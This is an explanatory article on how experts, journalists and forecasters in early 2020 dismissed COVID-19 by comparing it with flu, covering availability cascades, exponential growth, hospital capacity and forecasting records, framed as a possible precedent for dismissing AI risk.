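# Early-2020 dismissal of COVID-19 as a precedent for dismissing AI risk

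## The terms, the virus and the first ten weeks

COVID-19 is a respiratory disease that emerged in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019 and became a pandemic within three months. During the first ten weeks of 2020, many commentators, experts and officials in Western countries told the public that the virus was less of a concern than seasonal flu, and some mocked people who worried about it. On 22 January, President Donald Trump told CNBC that the United States had the virus under control. He declared a national emergency on 13 March.

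People who think advanced artificial intelligence could do very large-scale harm have since cited the episode as a precedent. They argue that confident dismissal was wrong in 2020 and that dismissal of AI risk arises in the same way. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the reassurance of early 2020 spread and what a member of the public could have known on a given day.

### Complacency cascades and availability cascades

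A *complacency cascade* is the spread of a belief that a danger is minor, in which people rely on what others have already said or are afraid to contradict them. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term. "Complacency" alone has a technical use in financial law, but with a much wider meaning. Schwarcz (2018), in *Regulating Complacency*, extends the word to herd behaviour, cognitive biases, over-reliance on rules of thumb and even panic.

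The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the closest established theory in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind. In an availability cascade, a belief about a risk seems more plausible the more often people repeat it in public, because each repetition makes it easier for the next person to recall.

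Two mechanisms drive the process, and the first is informational. Most people cannot test a water supply or read a toxicology paper, so they take the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. Schwarcz borrows a textbook illustration in which early diners pick restaurant A over restaurant B arbitrarily. Later diners infer that the others must know something, and ignore anything good they had heard about B. The crowd at A then reflects imitation more than the quality of the food, although nobody in it has reasoned badly. Kuran and Sunstein likewise hold that a rational person can join such a cascade. They add that a small shock may overturn the resulting consensus, because it rests on little information.

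The other mechanism is reputational. People voice the prevailing view to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. They may do so even without fear, because agreeing with the majority takes less explanation than dissenting. An official may even adjust her statements in advance to protect herself against a public mood that hasn't yet formed. The two mechanisms usually operate together. Kuran and Sunstein imagine two people who say that a waste site is dangerous and a third who has doubts but agrees with them to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth person sees three people who appear worried and becomes worried too.

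As this example suggests, the theory is mostly about excessive alarm. Its three main cases are the panic over buried chemicals at Love Canal in New York State, the scare over Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, and the airport security rules that followed the crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996. Kuran and Sunstein say briefly that the same process can also produce excessive calm. They write that whole nations may come to believe their environment is clean simply because that judgement is widespread. In a footnote, they add that the process can dampen concern about very serious dangers, and that such "unavailability errors" can account for large numbers of premature deaths. In their example, if the first reports describe a spill as minor, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish, the public hears little alarming talk, and no demand for action builds up. Different first reports about the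 same spill could have set off a panic.

These are asides and hypothetical cases, and other parts of the theory suggest the opposite. Kuran and Sunstein thought that news outlets seeking an audience generally stress danger over security. They also listed traits that make a risk harder to accept, including novelty, heavy media coverage, involuntary exposure and poorly understood mechanisms. The new coronavirus had all four, and only its apparently natural origin was reassuring. So the theory allows for a cascade of calm about such a virus but gives no particular reason to expect one.

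Kuran and Sunstein also do not count it as a cascade when millions of people react to an event at the same moment but independently of each other. Some of the early American calm may have been independent in this way, since people could misread the case counts on their own. Stover (2020), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, described people who heard that their area had few or no confirmed cases and drew the natural but mistaken conclusion that they were safe.

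### Four measures of an epidemic

Case counts are misleading partly because epidemics grow exponentially and partly because the counts are late and incomplete. Four quantities help in interpreting them.

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. An outbreak can grow if R0 is above 1 and tends to die out if it is below 1. With an R0 of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round of infection alone adds 1,024 cases. R0 does not measure how quickly those ten rounds pass, which depends on the interval between one infection and the next.

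Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. If the quantity grows by a constant fraction *r* each day, its doubling time in days is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*). Stover cites the statistician Nate Silver's estimate that US hospitalisations were rising by around 20 per cent a day in late March 2020, which gives a doubling time of 3.8 days. At that rate, a hospital with 10 COVID-19 patients would have almost 130 two weeks later.

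The case fatality rate is the share of confirmed cases that end in death, and the infection fatality rate is the share of all infections that do. Suppose 10,000 people catch a virus, laboratories confirm 1,000 of the infections, and 50 people die, all of them confirmed cases. The case fatality rate is 5 per cent and the infection fatality rate is 0.5 per cent. A gap of that size is plausible, because Stover estimated that the true number of American infections was at least ten times the confirmed count.

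Missed mild infections therefore make a virus look deadlier than it is. Delay makes it look less deadly, because people who will die may first be ill for weeks. If confirmed cases double every week and deaths follow confirmation by three weeks, today's death toll comes from a caseload one-eighth the size of today's, so dividing today's deaths by today's cases gives an eighth of the eventual rate. Both errors are present early in an epidemic, and it is hard to tell which is larger.

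### From the first reports to the pandemic declaration

*Listings of WHO's response to COVID-19* (WHO, 2020) is a detailed public chronology kept by the World Health Organization, the health agency of the United Nations. It dates the agency's own statements and the reports it received from governments. The agency is an interested party, and the Inquirer's *From outbreak to pandemic* notes that the United States was attacking its handling of the outbreak when the agency published the first version. The chronology is more useful for establishing what the agency announced publicly on each date than for judging its conduct.

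On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent local medical institutions an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause, according to *Timeline of China releasing information on COVID-19 and advancing international cooperation* (2020) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The next day, WHO's China office found a statement about the cases on the commission's website, and a report also appeared on ProMED, an international disease-alert service. An earlier WHO chronology (2020), since superseded, said that the commission "reported" the cluster, which left unclear who had told whom. *From outbreak to pandemic* puts the initial cluster at 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill.

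Over the following two weeks, an attentive reader could learn a good deal about the outbreak. WHO issued its first public outbreak report on 5 January and announced on 9 January that Chinese authorities had identified a new coronavirus. On 11 January WHO said it had received the virus's genetic sequences, and Chinese media reported the first death. Thailand reported the first case outside China on 13 January. Outsiders could not yet tell whether the virus passed readily from person to person, and local suppression made this harder. The Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response* records that on 3 January Wuhan police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for spreading "false rumours".

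WHO publicly gave two different messages on 14 January. At a press briefing, it said that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible" among the 41 confirmed Chinese cases. On Twitter, it relayed the preliminary Chinese finding of "no clear evidence" of human-to-human transmission. The statements are compatible, since a lack of clear evidence after two weeks of investigation does not rule out transmission, but the tweet was much more reassuring. According to the Lowy Institute, Chinese health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call that same day.

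The doubt about transmission lasted only another week. On 19 January, WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific tweeted that there was evidence of limited human-to-human spread. By 21 January it said it was "very clear" that at least some such spread was occurring, and pointed to infections among health workers. The United States reported its first confirmed case that day. From then on, anyone who followed the agency's announcements could tell that people were catching the virus from each other, and not only from animals at one market.

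On 23 January the Chinese government closed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. Outsiders could see that this was a drastic step, even without the data behind it. On the same day WHO's emergency committee split evenly over whether the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations. Several members thought they had too little information for a yes-or-no choice with no intermediate level of warning. People looking for official guidance therefore got mixed signals. France reported three cases on 24 January, the first in Europe.

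A week later, on 30 January, the committee changed its advice and WHO declared the emergency. Outside China there were still only 98 cases, in 18 countries, and no deaths. Eight of those people, in Germany, Japan, Vietnam and the United States, had caught the virus outside China. People could cite the small total as a reason for calm or those eight infections as a reason for worry.

By 4 February the case count outside China had reached 176, up from 98 five days earlier. These public figures implied a doubling time of about six days. That was a rough guide at best, because many of the cases were travellers from China and the count depended on who was being tested. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told member states that 99 per cent of cases were in China and that the rest of the world had "a window of opportunity" to prepare. At the same meeting WHO staff said that people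 without symptoms might shed the virus, though nobody yet knew how often this happened or whether it led to further infections.

For the next two and a half weeks, the crisis still looked mainly Chinese to people in Europe and North America, and articles that ranked the virus below the flu as a threat found receptive readers. That view became much harder to maintain after 21 February, when Italian doctors identified an outbreak spreading locally in Lombardy. Within days the government had sealed off the affected towns. European readers could now see that the virus had been circulating undetected in a rich country with a modern health service.

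On 24 February the leaders of a joint mission of WHO and Chinese experts presented their findings and warned that much of the world was "not yet ready, in mindset and materially" to do what China had done. The next day Nancy Messonnier, a senior official at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told reporters that she expected the virus to spread in American communities and that people should prepare for serious disruption to daily life. The president declared an emergency more than two weeks later.

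Confirmed cases worldwide passed 100,000 on 7 March, and two days later Italy extended its lockdown to the whole country. On 11 March WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic, citing alarming spread and severity as well as "alarming levels of inaction". The announcement contained little new information about the virus for regular readers of the agency's briefings. On 13 March, seven weeks after France reported its three cases, Tedros said that Europe had more reported cases and deaths than the rest of the world combined, apart from China. By Stover's account, many Americans had only just begun to worry, as the outbreak started to disrupt their own lives.

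## What the dismissive coverage said, and why the flu comparison misled

On 24 January 2020, the day after the Chinese government closed off Wuhan, the health news service now called KFF Health News released an early and widely reprinted example of the reassuring coverage. USA Today ran the article, and FlaglerLive reprinted it in Florida as *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* (2020). The reprint opens by describing a deadly virus that was spreading from state to state and had killed at least 39 children, and identifies it as influenza only in the second paragraph. The reporter called influenza a far greater threat to Americans than the new coronavirus. Over the next five weeks, journalists at many outlets made the same comparison. Some mocked worried people, and others warned that fear would do more damage than the disease.

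### Articles that ranked the flu above the virus

BuzzFeed News published the best-known example on 28 January. *Can We Afford Freedom of Press in a Pandemic?*, a later Liberal Currents essay on the American media, gives the original BuzzFeed headline as "Don't Worry About The Coronavirus. Worry About The Flu." The article itself was much more careful. It gave early estimates of R0 from 1.3 to 3.8, and cited a commentary in the medical journal The Lancet that put the death rate at 2.9 per cent and warned against complacency. But one subheading told people in the United States to be "way more worried about the flu", and the reporter supported this by citing more than 5,000 American flu deaths in the first two weeks of the year. BuzzFeed later changed the headline because people were still sharing the story, and explained that the original had relied on information available in late January.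 That is true of the case counts, but the R0 estimates and the Lancet commentary were also available then, and they were evidence against the headline.

By the next day the comparison had appeared in outlets with very different politics. Axios (2020) told readers that if they were anxious about the coronavirus but had skipped their flu shot, they had things backwards. The Washington Times (2020), a conservative newspaper, introduced the flu as the other virus that had already reached the general population. The left-wing magazine Mother Jones (2020) also made the comparison, and on 26 March its editors added a note saying that they had updated the headline and that the story reflected official guidance at the time. *Get a flu shot, but don't get coronavirus paranoia* (Schmidt, 2020), published by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, predicted that the epidemic would taper off like those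 before it.

On 1 February, a Washington Post headline beginning "Get a grippe, America" called flu a much bigger threat than the coronavirus "for now". Other headlines used similar qualifiers. KQED's *The Flu Is Still a Bigger Health Threat in the U.S* (2020) carried an update dated 27 February, two days after Nancy Messonnier of the CDC had told Americans to prepare for serious disruption. "For now" and "still" kept these headlines accurate, but did not indicate how soon the ranking might change.

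On 31 January, the explanatory news site Vox posted a question-and-answer tweet that ended: "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No." The article it promoted was less certain. In it, Julia Belluz wrote that the virus was unlikely to spread widely in the United States, but that there were too many unknowns and people should brace for an escalation. Vox deleted the tweet on 24 March. TheWrap's *Vox Deletes January Tweet About Coronavirus That Really Has Not Aged Well* quotes Vox's explanation that the tweet "no longer reflects the current reality" of the story. The Washington Examiner reasonably objected that the tweet had been an incorrect forecast, not a description of current reality.

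### Ridicule and warnings against overreaction

Two weeks after that tweet, on 13 February, the technology site Recode published an article by Shirin Ghaffary about nervous Silicon Valley investors and executives, some of whom had stopped shaking hands. Liberal Currents says the the article was meant to mock their "deep, paranoid fear about bodies and disease". Ghaffary reported that local health officials considered the risk low and the cases contained. She also quoted an anonymous Google employee who found it odd that staff in Beijing were working from home over an outbreak in Wuhan, as if people in Chicago had gone home because of one in New York. Liberal Currents replied that sending the Chicago staff home would be perfectly sensible, because so many people travel between the two cities every day.

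Other writers dismissed the virus more gently, or with jokes. The Philadelphia Inquirer's cartoonist, Tornoe (2020), in *With coronavirus, the flu gets no respect*, imagined people locking their doors, putting plastic bags over their heads and refusing to look at China on a map. In a Tennessee newspaper, Foss (2020), in *Let's stick to the facts on the coronavirus*, told readers that they did not need a surgical mask at the office to fight an "imported" enemy, and that if they felt ill it was more likely "the familiar horse". Medical students are taught that hoofbeats usually mean horses, not zebras. This was a sound use of base rates for someone in Tennessee with a cough on 5 February, but it had no bearing on whether the virus would be common there by April.

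The warnings against overreaction rested on a more serious argument. In *Beware the pandemic panic*, a New York Times column of 29 January, Manjoo (2020) worried less about the illness than about what frightened governments would do. Manjoo wrote that authorities had often used quarantines to persecute marginalised people, and that emergency rules could outlive their justification. The example was the American restriction on blood donation by men who have sex with men, still in force long after its scientific basis had gone. Manjoo also recalled how fear of Ebola in 2014 had turned into a partisan campaign for isolation, and concluded that panic "will hurt us far more than it'll help".

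That history is relevant to the harm bad policy can do. But to conclude that panic was the larger danger, Manjoo also needed an estimate of what the virus might do. The column gave only the death toll to date, just over 130, and said the outbreak was so far not much more frightening than SARS or MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases that had each killed fewer than a thousand people. Manjoo also relied on WHO's decision not to declare an emergency, which WHO reversed the next day. *Coronavirus Is What You Get When You Ignore Science* (2020), Manjoo's column of 4 March, urged readers to pray for "the precautionary principle", the idea that people should guard against a serious harm before they have proof of it.

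Two other opinion pieces appeared after WHO's declaration. On 31 January the Los Angeles Times ran *International overreaction to the coronavirus is more dangerous than the virus itself* by Mason (2020), an anthropologist who had written a book on Chinese public health. Mason wrote that the Chinese authorities should lift their broad quarantines of people who weren't sick. On 5 February the New York Times ran "Who Says It's Not Safe to Travel to China?", in which a reporter on the tourism industry called the travel ban unjust and ineffective.

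It was possible to oppose travel bans and still take the virus seriously. The epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo (2020) opposed them at the start of February in a Washington Post article, *Past epidemics prove fighting coronavirus with travel bans is a mistake*, partly because she thought the epidemic was already too large to contain. She also argued that the bans could leave people less safe in other ways. Critics later listed her article among pieces that had played down the threat, although she had called for work on limiting the epidemic's effects.

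Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, wrote on 28 February that people were worrying irrationally. He blamed probability neglect, a tendency to react to how terrible an outcome would be without regard to how likely it is. Liberal Currents notes that by 26 March he was arguing that a cost-benefit analysis justified strong measures against the virus, without mentioning his earlier article. The diagnosis of probability neglect is only right if the probability is low, and in late February people disagreed about whether it was.

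### Articles that took the threat seriously

Coverage varied widely in the same weeks, sometimes on the same site. As early as 22 January, STAT, a health news outlet with about 30 experienced reporters, was describing possible transmission by people with mild symptoms or none. This mattered because health workers cannot isolate carriers they have no reason to suspect. Six days later, BuzzFeed was still repeating the CDC's statement that it had no evidence of early infectiousness.

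In the Washington Post of 30 January, the former CDC director Tom Frieden wrote that the next pandemic was coming and that the country was not prepared for it, whether or not this virus turned out to be the one. On 4 February, the same paper published *It's time for a 'no regrets' approach to coronavirus* (Konyndyk, 2020), in which Jeremy Konyndyk, who had worked on disaster response in the Obama administration, called on officials to start preparing for the worst case at once. Critics attacked the Daily Beast for a 6 February column about flu deaths among children, but the site had run an article about the worst case for a coronavirus pandemic one day earlier. Three days after its "No", Vox tweeted that the virus was on track to become a pandemic.

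Even the advice columns varied. *Lessons That Go Beyond the Coronavirus Outbreak* (2020), a piece for the New York Times' Upshot section, opened by promising that "for once, instead of telling you not to worry", the writer would suggest using the fear. Most of the rest was about washing hands, but the opening is a small piece of evidence that health columnists normally told readers not to worry.

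Kelsey Piper, a staff writer at Vox, published "Don't scold people for worrying about the coronavirus" on 6 February. In the extract quoted in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, she granted that flu had killed more people in January, but added that the coronavirus might kill more in February and that nobody yet understood its scope. She reported 24,324 cases in China, 3,887 of them new that day. Those figures imply growth of 19 per cent in a day, or a doubling time of about four days if that rate continued. She also noted signs that the official count was too low.

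Piper badly underestimated the virus. She thought it "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" and wrote that deaths could climb into the tens of thousands if containment failed. But she argued that nobody knew enough to promise people they would be fine. She quoted the risk-communication expert Peter Sandman, who advised reporters to stress "the high likelihood that things will get worse" and the real possibility that they would get much worse. The blogger at Slate Star Codex admired the article for this reason. He thought most journalists had failed at deciding what to do under uncertainty, and that this was worse than making a wrong forecast.

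### What the lists of failures leave out

Most people who remember these headlines probably first saw them later, in lists. The Federalist's *Hypocritical Media Downplays Wuhan Virus for Weeks Then Critiques Fox News* (2020) is typical. The conservative magazine published it on 24 March, after the Fox News host Tucker Carlson had shown viewers a series of such headlines, and its first example was the Vox tweet. Carlson and the magazine were responding to mainstream outlets that were criticising Fox for playing down the virus, so they had every reason to pick only the worst examples.

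The most detailed reply is The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19*. Its writer, who had often criticised left-wing bias in the press, examined a popular collage of headlines that supposedly showed the media's failures. Many came from local television stations, a Canadian daily and a Norwegian business site, and one was from an Atlantic article titled "You're Likely to Get the Coronavirus". She also checked a claim that two reassuring Washington Post articles were part of a campaign against the president's restrictions on travel from China, and found that neither mentioned the restrictions. By her account, the Post had already run an editorial and several opinion pieces calling for action before it published the article telling America to "get a grippe".

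This refutes the charge of a coordinated campaign, but it can't show that most of the reporting was sound. The Bulwark's examples of good coverage are also a selection, made by a defender of the press. The essayist at Liberal Currents thinks the professional press did better than its critics allow and changed its view within about six weeks, which would be respectable on almost any other story. He is harder on headlines and promotional tweets, because far more people see those than read the article. By that reasoning, the caution in Belluz's article does little to excuse Vox's tweet.

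Researchers have measured some of the coverage, though mostly from March onwards. *Topic Analysis of Traditional and Social Media News Coverage* (Chipidza, Akbaripourdibazar and colleagues, 2021) analysed 3,271 newspaper articles, 40 cable news transcripts, 96,000 tweets and 1,000 Reddit posts from 4 to 12 March 2020, using software that groups words that tend to occur together. Politics and economics took up more of the coverage than public health did. One of the three word groups from Twitter had "overreaction" among its defining words, and some of the tweets behind it told people to get over themselves. Some of the public was evidently still dismissive in the week that Italy locked down. But the method sorts texts by subject, so it can't separate a reassuring article about case numbers from an alarming one.

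*Portrayal of risk information and its impact on audiences' risk perception* (Wiedicke, Stehr and Rossmann, 2024) reviews several other studies that coded news items for their message. One compared Argentina, Germany, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea and the United States, and found that journalists wrote mainly about the consequences of the virus and the action people were taking against it. They wrote about each of these more often than they told the public not to worry. Ebrahim (2022), in *The corona chronicles*, found that online headlines in Italy, the United States and South Africa during March 2020 portrayed a lethal pandemic.

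None of these studies counts the flu comparisons made in late January and February, so they don't show what share of the coverage was dismissive when it mattered most. But the dated articles show that the comparison was common and respectable, and that it appeared in prominent outlets on the left and the right. It is therefore worth asking why so many people found it convincing.

### Deaths so far against a whole season

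Most of the figures were accurate. In early February, an American was much more likely to die of flu that week than of COVID-19, and a flu shot was good advice. In early March the columnist Justin Fox, in *How Bad Is the Coronavirus?*, quoted the White House chief of staff's remark that "the flu kills people" and agreed that it was true. Writers went wrong when they used a ranking of current harm to judge whether people should worry about the future.

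The coverage compared a few weeks of coronavirus deaths, nearly all in a single Chinese province, with a flu season that had been running across the United States since October. It also compared CDC estimates of flu totals, which allow for people whom doctors never tested, with a coronavirus toll that included only confirmed deaths.

Dismissive articles cited the latest ratio of flu deaths to coronavirus deaths as grounds for calm, but comparing the articles would have shown that the ratio was falling quickly. On 29 January The Washington Times set about 130 coronavirus deaths against 8,200 from flu, a ratio of 63 to one. Within a week or so, the figures in a Scientific American article excerpted in Subjective Newsreader's *8 February 2020* (2020) were 429 and 10,000, or 23 to one. On 10 February the subheading of *The Fear of the Coronavirus, and the Reality of the Flu* (2020), on the medical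 trade site HCPLive, put the coronavirus toll at a tenth of the flu's and called it "the smaller issue". The ratio had dropped from 63 to 10 in twelve days, halving every four or five days.

Some journalists made the same mistake about infectiousness. A February story on Medical Xpress (2020) described the coronavirus as apparently much less infectious than flu, partly because only two of the twelve American patients had caught it in the US, each from a spouse. The sample was very small, and most of the patients were travellers whom health workers had identified and isolated, so their cases showed little about how the virus would spread among people nobody was monitoring.

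### Growth

Take an invented country in which 100 people have caught a virus and the total doubles every five days. Sixty days is long enough for twelve doublings:

100 × 2¹² = 409,600

By day 60, about 410,000 people have been infected. Someone who saw the total rise by 100 in the first five days, and expected another 100 every five days, would have predicted 1,300. On day 30, halfway through, the total is 6,400, less than 2 per cent of the day 60 figure.

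Deaths give an even weaker signal. Suppose 0.7 per cent of infected people die, each three weeks after infection. On day 30, about two people have died. On day 60, with 410,000 people infected, the death toll is about 156, and a journalist could still truthfully write that flu had killed fifty times as many. About 2,700 of the people already infected will still die, even if nobody else catches the virus.

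A five-day doubling time was not an extreme assumption. Axios gave the death toll as 106 on 29 January. About three weeks later, TheBlaze reported 1,868 deaths in China, so the toll had doubled roughly every five days. Lockdowns were slowing the Chinese epidemic by then, and no outbreak keeps doubling at a constant rate. But the cases WHO reported outside China had also been doubling about every six days at the start of February.

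Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate this kind of growth exponential growth bias. People extend a curve as if it were a straight line, adding a similar amount in each period instead of multiplying. We can't tell from the articles whether their writers had this bias or just didn't consider the future, but either way they argued from the present level. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex remembers hearing a similar argument, that there was no reason to panic when the country had only ten cases. He compared it to staying calm about an asteroid because it was still several weeks away.

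### A population without immunity

Many people have some protection against flu, from vaccination or earlier infections. The protection is patchy, and KFF Health News put the vaccine's effectiveness as low as 19 per cent in some years, but it helps keep each season within a familiar range. Nobody had comparable protection against the new virus. Scientific American (2020) noted in its own flu comparison that there was no vaccine and that researchers hoped to begin the first trial within three months.

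The R0 estimates in the BuzzFeed article suggest how widely the virus could spread. If people don't change their behaviour, an epidemic stops growing only once about 1 − 1/R0 of the population is immune. That share is half for an R0 of 2 and 60 per cent for an R0 of 2.5. For BuzzFeed's range of 1.3 to 3.8, it runs from 23 to 74 per cent. The share eventually infected is usually higher, because the virus keeps infecting people while the epidemic subsides.

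A second illustration uses the American population of about 330 million. If 60 per cent of them catch the virus and 0.7 per cent of those infected die, the toll is:

330,000,000 × 0.60 × 0.007 ≈ 1.4 million

In *Amid Coronavirus Scare, U.S. Counts Thousands of Flu Deaths* (2020), an NPR report carried by WVTF in late January, an epidemiologist put the deaths from the two previous flu seasons at 34,000 and 61,000. The illustration's result is about 23 times the larger figure. It assumes that nobody takes precautions, so it is a measure of what was at stake, not a forecast. Nobody could have been sure of the 0.7 per cent figure in February, either.

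The conclusion does not depend much on that figure. With a fatality rate of 0.1 per cent, about the rate usually quoted for flu, the same calculation gives 198,000 deaths, more than three times the toll of the bad flu season. Even if the virus had been no deadlier than flu to each person it infected, it could have killed far more people because it could infect so many more.

Alarmed commentators also miscalculated. In mid-February TheBlaze quoted the journalist Saagar Enjeti, who started from an epidemiologist's estimate that a pandemic might infect 40 to 70 per cent of the world. He applied a death rate of 2.3 per cent to the lower figure and got 64 million dead. The 2.3 per cent was the death rate among confirmed cases, so applying it to all infections overstates the toll.

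The history of SARS was a real precedent and the best reason to expect nothing like this. Its R0 was about 3, higher than many estimates for the new virus, but health authorities stopped it after roughly 8,000 infections and 774 deaths. They did this by isolating patients, which pushed the average number of new infections per case below one. But SARS patients almost always had a high fever, which officials could detect with a thermometer, and patients mostly became infectious late in the illness. The early reports of mild and symptomless cases of the new virus were a reason to doubt that the same methods would work again.

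Containment was therefore possible but far from certain. The argument at Slate Star Codex is about how to act on such odds. Its author asked how confident the journalists had been that the virus wouldn't become a disaster, and suggested that even a 10 per cent chance of one should have been the headline. On the figures above, a 10 per cent chance of 1.4 million deaths is an expected 140,000 deaths, more than double the toll of the bad flu season. To expect more deaths from flu, someone would have had to be at least 95 per cent sure that the epidemic would be contained.

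### Hospitals

The calculations so far add each death from the virus to the total, as though the rest of medicine would go on as usual. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci rejected that assumption in an Atlantic essay of 24 March, reprinted by Defense One as *It Wasn't Just Trump Who Got It Wrong*. She wrote that flu deaths and road deaths do add up this way, because they are predictable and hospitals plan for both. But hospitals in rich countries keep little spare capacity, since empty beds are expensive, so when an unexpected epidemic arrives in the middle of a flu season, beyond a certain point another patient means that someone else goes without care.

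A disease can quickly become deadlier when hospitals fill up. If a hospital has 100 intensive-care beds and 80 are full in a normal winter, it can take 20 patients with a new disease. If that number doubles in five days, 20 people are left without a bed, some of whom may have had a heart attack or been in a car crash. The fatality rate then rises for both the new disease and unrelated conditions, even though the virus itself has not changed.

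Tufekci argued that the warning signs were public by 29 January. The virus caused severe pneumonia directly, whereas flu more often leaves people open to a second infection, so COVID-19 patients would need ventilators and specialist nurses. Shortages would also spread from one part of the system to another. Without enough masks, hospitals would postpone operations that did not seem urgent, and some patients would die as a result. If manufacturers rushed to make the thin swabs needed for testing, they would make less of something else. For these reasons, Tufekci thought the low fatality rate for younger people was little comfort. She thought "flatten the curve" was good advice even for people in little danger themselves, because slowing the spread would keep beds free for others.

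She was writing after hospitals in northern Italy had run into this problem, so she may have had the benefit of hindsight. But Konyndyk had warned seven weeks earlier that an outbreak like Wuhan's would "badly strain hospitals and clinics" in the United States. He opened his article by noting that hospitals in Wuhan were already turning patients away. In mid-February Belluz wrote at Vox that a pandemic could overwhelm a country's health system.

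## What experts expected and what they told the public

Journalists who compared the virus with flu were mostly quoting doctors and health officials. The best-known example came from William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University. "Coronavirus will be a blip on the horizon in comparison," he told KFF Health News for an article published on 24 January. "The risk is trivial." The first sentence is a forecast, though the second could be read as describing only the risk that week.

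### Statements by doctors

Several outlets repeated Schaffner's remark within days, so people who saw it more than once were still hearing one expert's opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reprinted the article on 29 January, and Axios put the "blip" sentence in the bottom line of a newsletter item. The McCook Gazette, a small Nebraska newspaper, used it just after reporting that the virus seemed to be spreading in Germany, Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam. Schaffner also told The Washington Times that the risk from influenza was "real and present".

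The original article included reasons to doubt him. The KFF Health News reporter noted that each patient appeared to be infecting about two others and that nobody had antibodies. She also quoted Michael Osterholm, an infectious-disease specialist at the University of Minnesota, on how unpredictable coronaviruses could be. In 2015 a single MERS patient had infected 82 people at one of Seoul's best hospitals.

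KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus … Until It Was Too Late*, a late-2020 investigation, collects other examples. On 24 January the medical historian Howard Markel questioned China's lockdown in the Washington Post, writing that the virus "may not be highly contagious, and it may not be all that deadly". He presented this only as a possibility, which was fair at the time. On 18 February the medical journal JAMA released a podcast titled "The 2020 Influenza Epidemic — More Serious Than Coronavirus in the US". A week later, around when Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told Americans to prepare for disruption, JAMA published a large infographic that stressed the dangers of flu and played down the new virus.

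On 2 March, ten days after Italian doctors identified the outbreak in Lombardy, Paul Offit, who had led the development of a rotavirus vaccine, said on PBS that he couldn't imagine the virus causing "even one-tenth of the damage that influenza causes every year" in the United States. He also expected it to fade in the summer.

### How "low for now" became a forecast

Government officials were usually more careful. Axios' *Americans still have low risk of coronavirus infection, CDC says* (2020) quotes Messonnier telling reporters in late January that "at this time" the virus was not spreading in American communities and the risk remained low. The CDC had also acknowledged that the virus might cause a pandemic. Both statements were accurate, and anyone who remembered that a pandemic was possible would have known that the low risk might not last.

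An editor could easily drop the qualifier. On 29 January, the headline of KFF Health News' *Azar Reiterates Willingness To Declare Public Emergency* (2020), part of its daily digest of health coverage, said that Americans "For Now Are At Low Risk". The next day, the headline of KFF Health News' *Trump To Assemble U.S. Task Force To Tackle Coronavirus* (2020) ended with "Americans Are At Low Risk". Two headlines from one digest are only an illustration, but dropping "For Now" turned a report on the present into a general assurance.

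Readers could also mistake a statement about current risk for a forecast. Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes in *On "armchair epidemiology"* how a friend asked him on 4 February what level of precaution was necessary. He replied within two minutes that "for now" the risk from ordinary flu was much greater, but that the virus was worth watching. He later called this reply "correct" in the strict sense, and apologised for it publicly after both of his friend's parents caught COVID-19. Precautions guard against future harm, so an answer about current risk was bound to sound like advice about the coming weeks.

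Some experts made their reassurances conditional. One who answered questions for PBS said that many more Americans would die of flu because it had so many more cases, then discussed what might happen if containment failed and coronavirus cases rose. President Trump repeated the reassurances without the conditions. According to KFF Health News, he picked up on many of the experts' remarks and predicted that the virus would disappear by April.

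### What forecasters expected

Schaffner and Offit did not give probabilities, but others published numerical forecasts in the same weeks. These forecasts are the best evidence of what well-informed people expected. Some came from "superforecasters", whom the company Good Judgment selects for their past accuracy. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that commissioned forecasts from them, describes the original group as the most accurate 1 to 2 per cent of participants in government-funded tournaments between 2011 and 2015.

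Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), the public version of one such question, opened on 28 January, when WHO had reported 2,798 cases. It asked for the total on 20 March, and the highest of the five possible answers was "More than 200,000". The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *It's the ignorance, stupid* records that a group of superforecasters gave that outcome a 3 per cent chance on 20 February and saw no reason to revise it two weeks later. WHO's count had passed 200,000 by 19 March.

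The forecasters were slow to change their minds even in the last week. On 13 March, according to Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), they put 86 per cent on a total between 100,000 and 200,000 cases, and 13 per cent on a higher one. Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, noted that cases had risen by about 7,000 in a day to 125,288 and "at this rate" would reach around 190,000 by the deadline, though it added that the count could easily rise faster. That projection assumes a constant daily increase. The day's rise was about 6 per cent, and eight more days of growth at that percentage would give roughly 198,000. The daily increase had just jumped from 5,000 to 7,000, so a total above 200,000 looks much closer to an even bet than to 13 per cent.

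*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) is the most detailed record of specialists' expectations. Between mid-February and mid-May 2020, McAndrew and Reich ran 13 surveys of researchers who model infectious diseases. Forty-one experts took part, and 15 to 22 answered each week. For most numerical questions, each expert gave a range or a set of probabilities, and McAndrew and Reich averaged the results with equal weights.

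McAndrew and Reich found that in the first four surveys, the panel's median forecast of confirmed American cases at the end of the week was too low by an average of 51 per cent. In the first five surveys, the typical expert did worse than an "unskilled forecaster", a hypothetical person who gives equal probability to every figure between the lowest and highest that anyone on the panel proposed.

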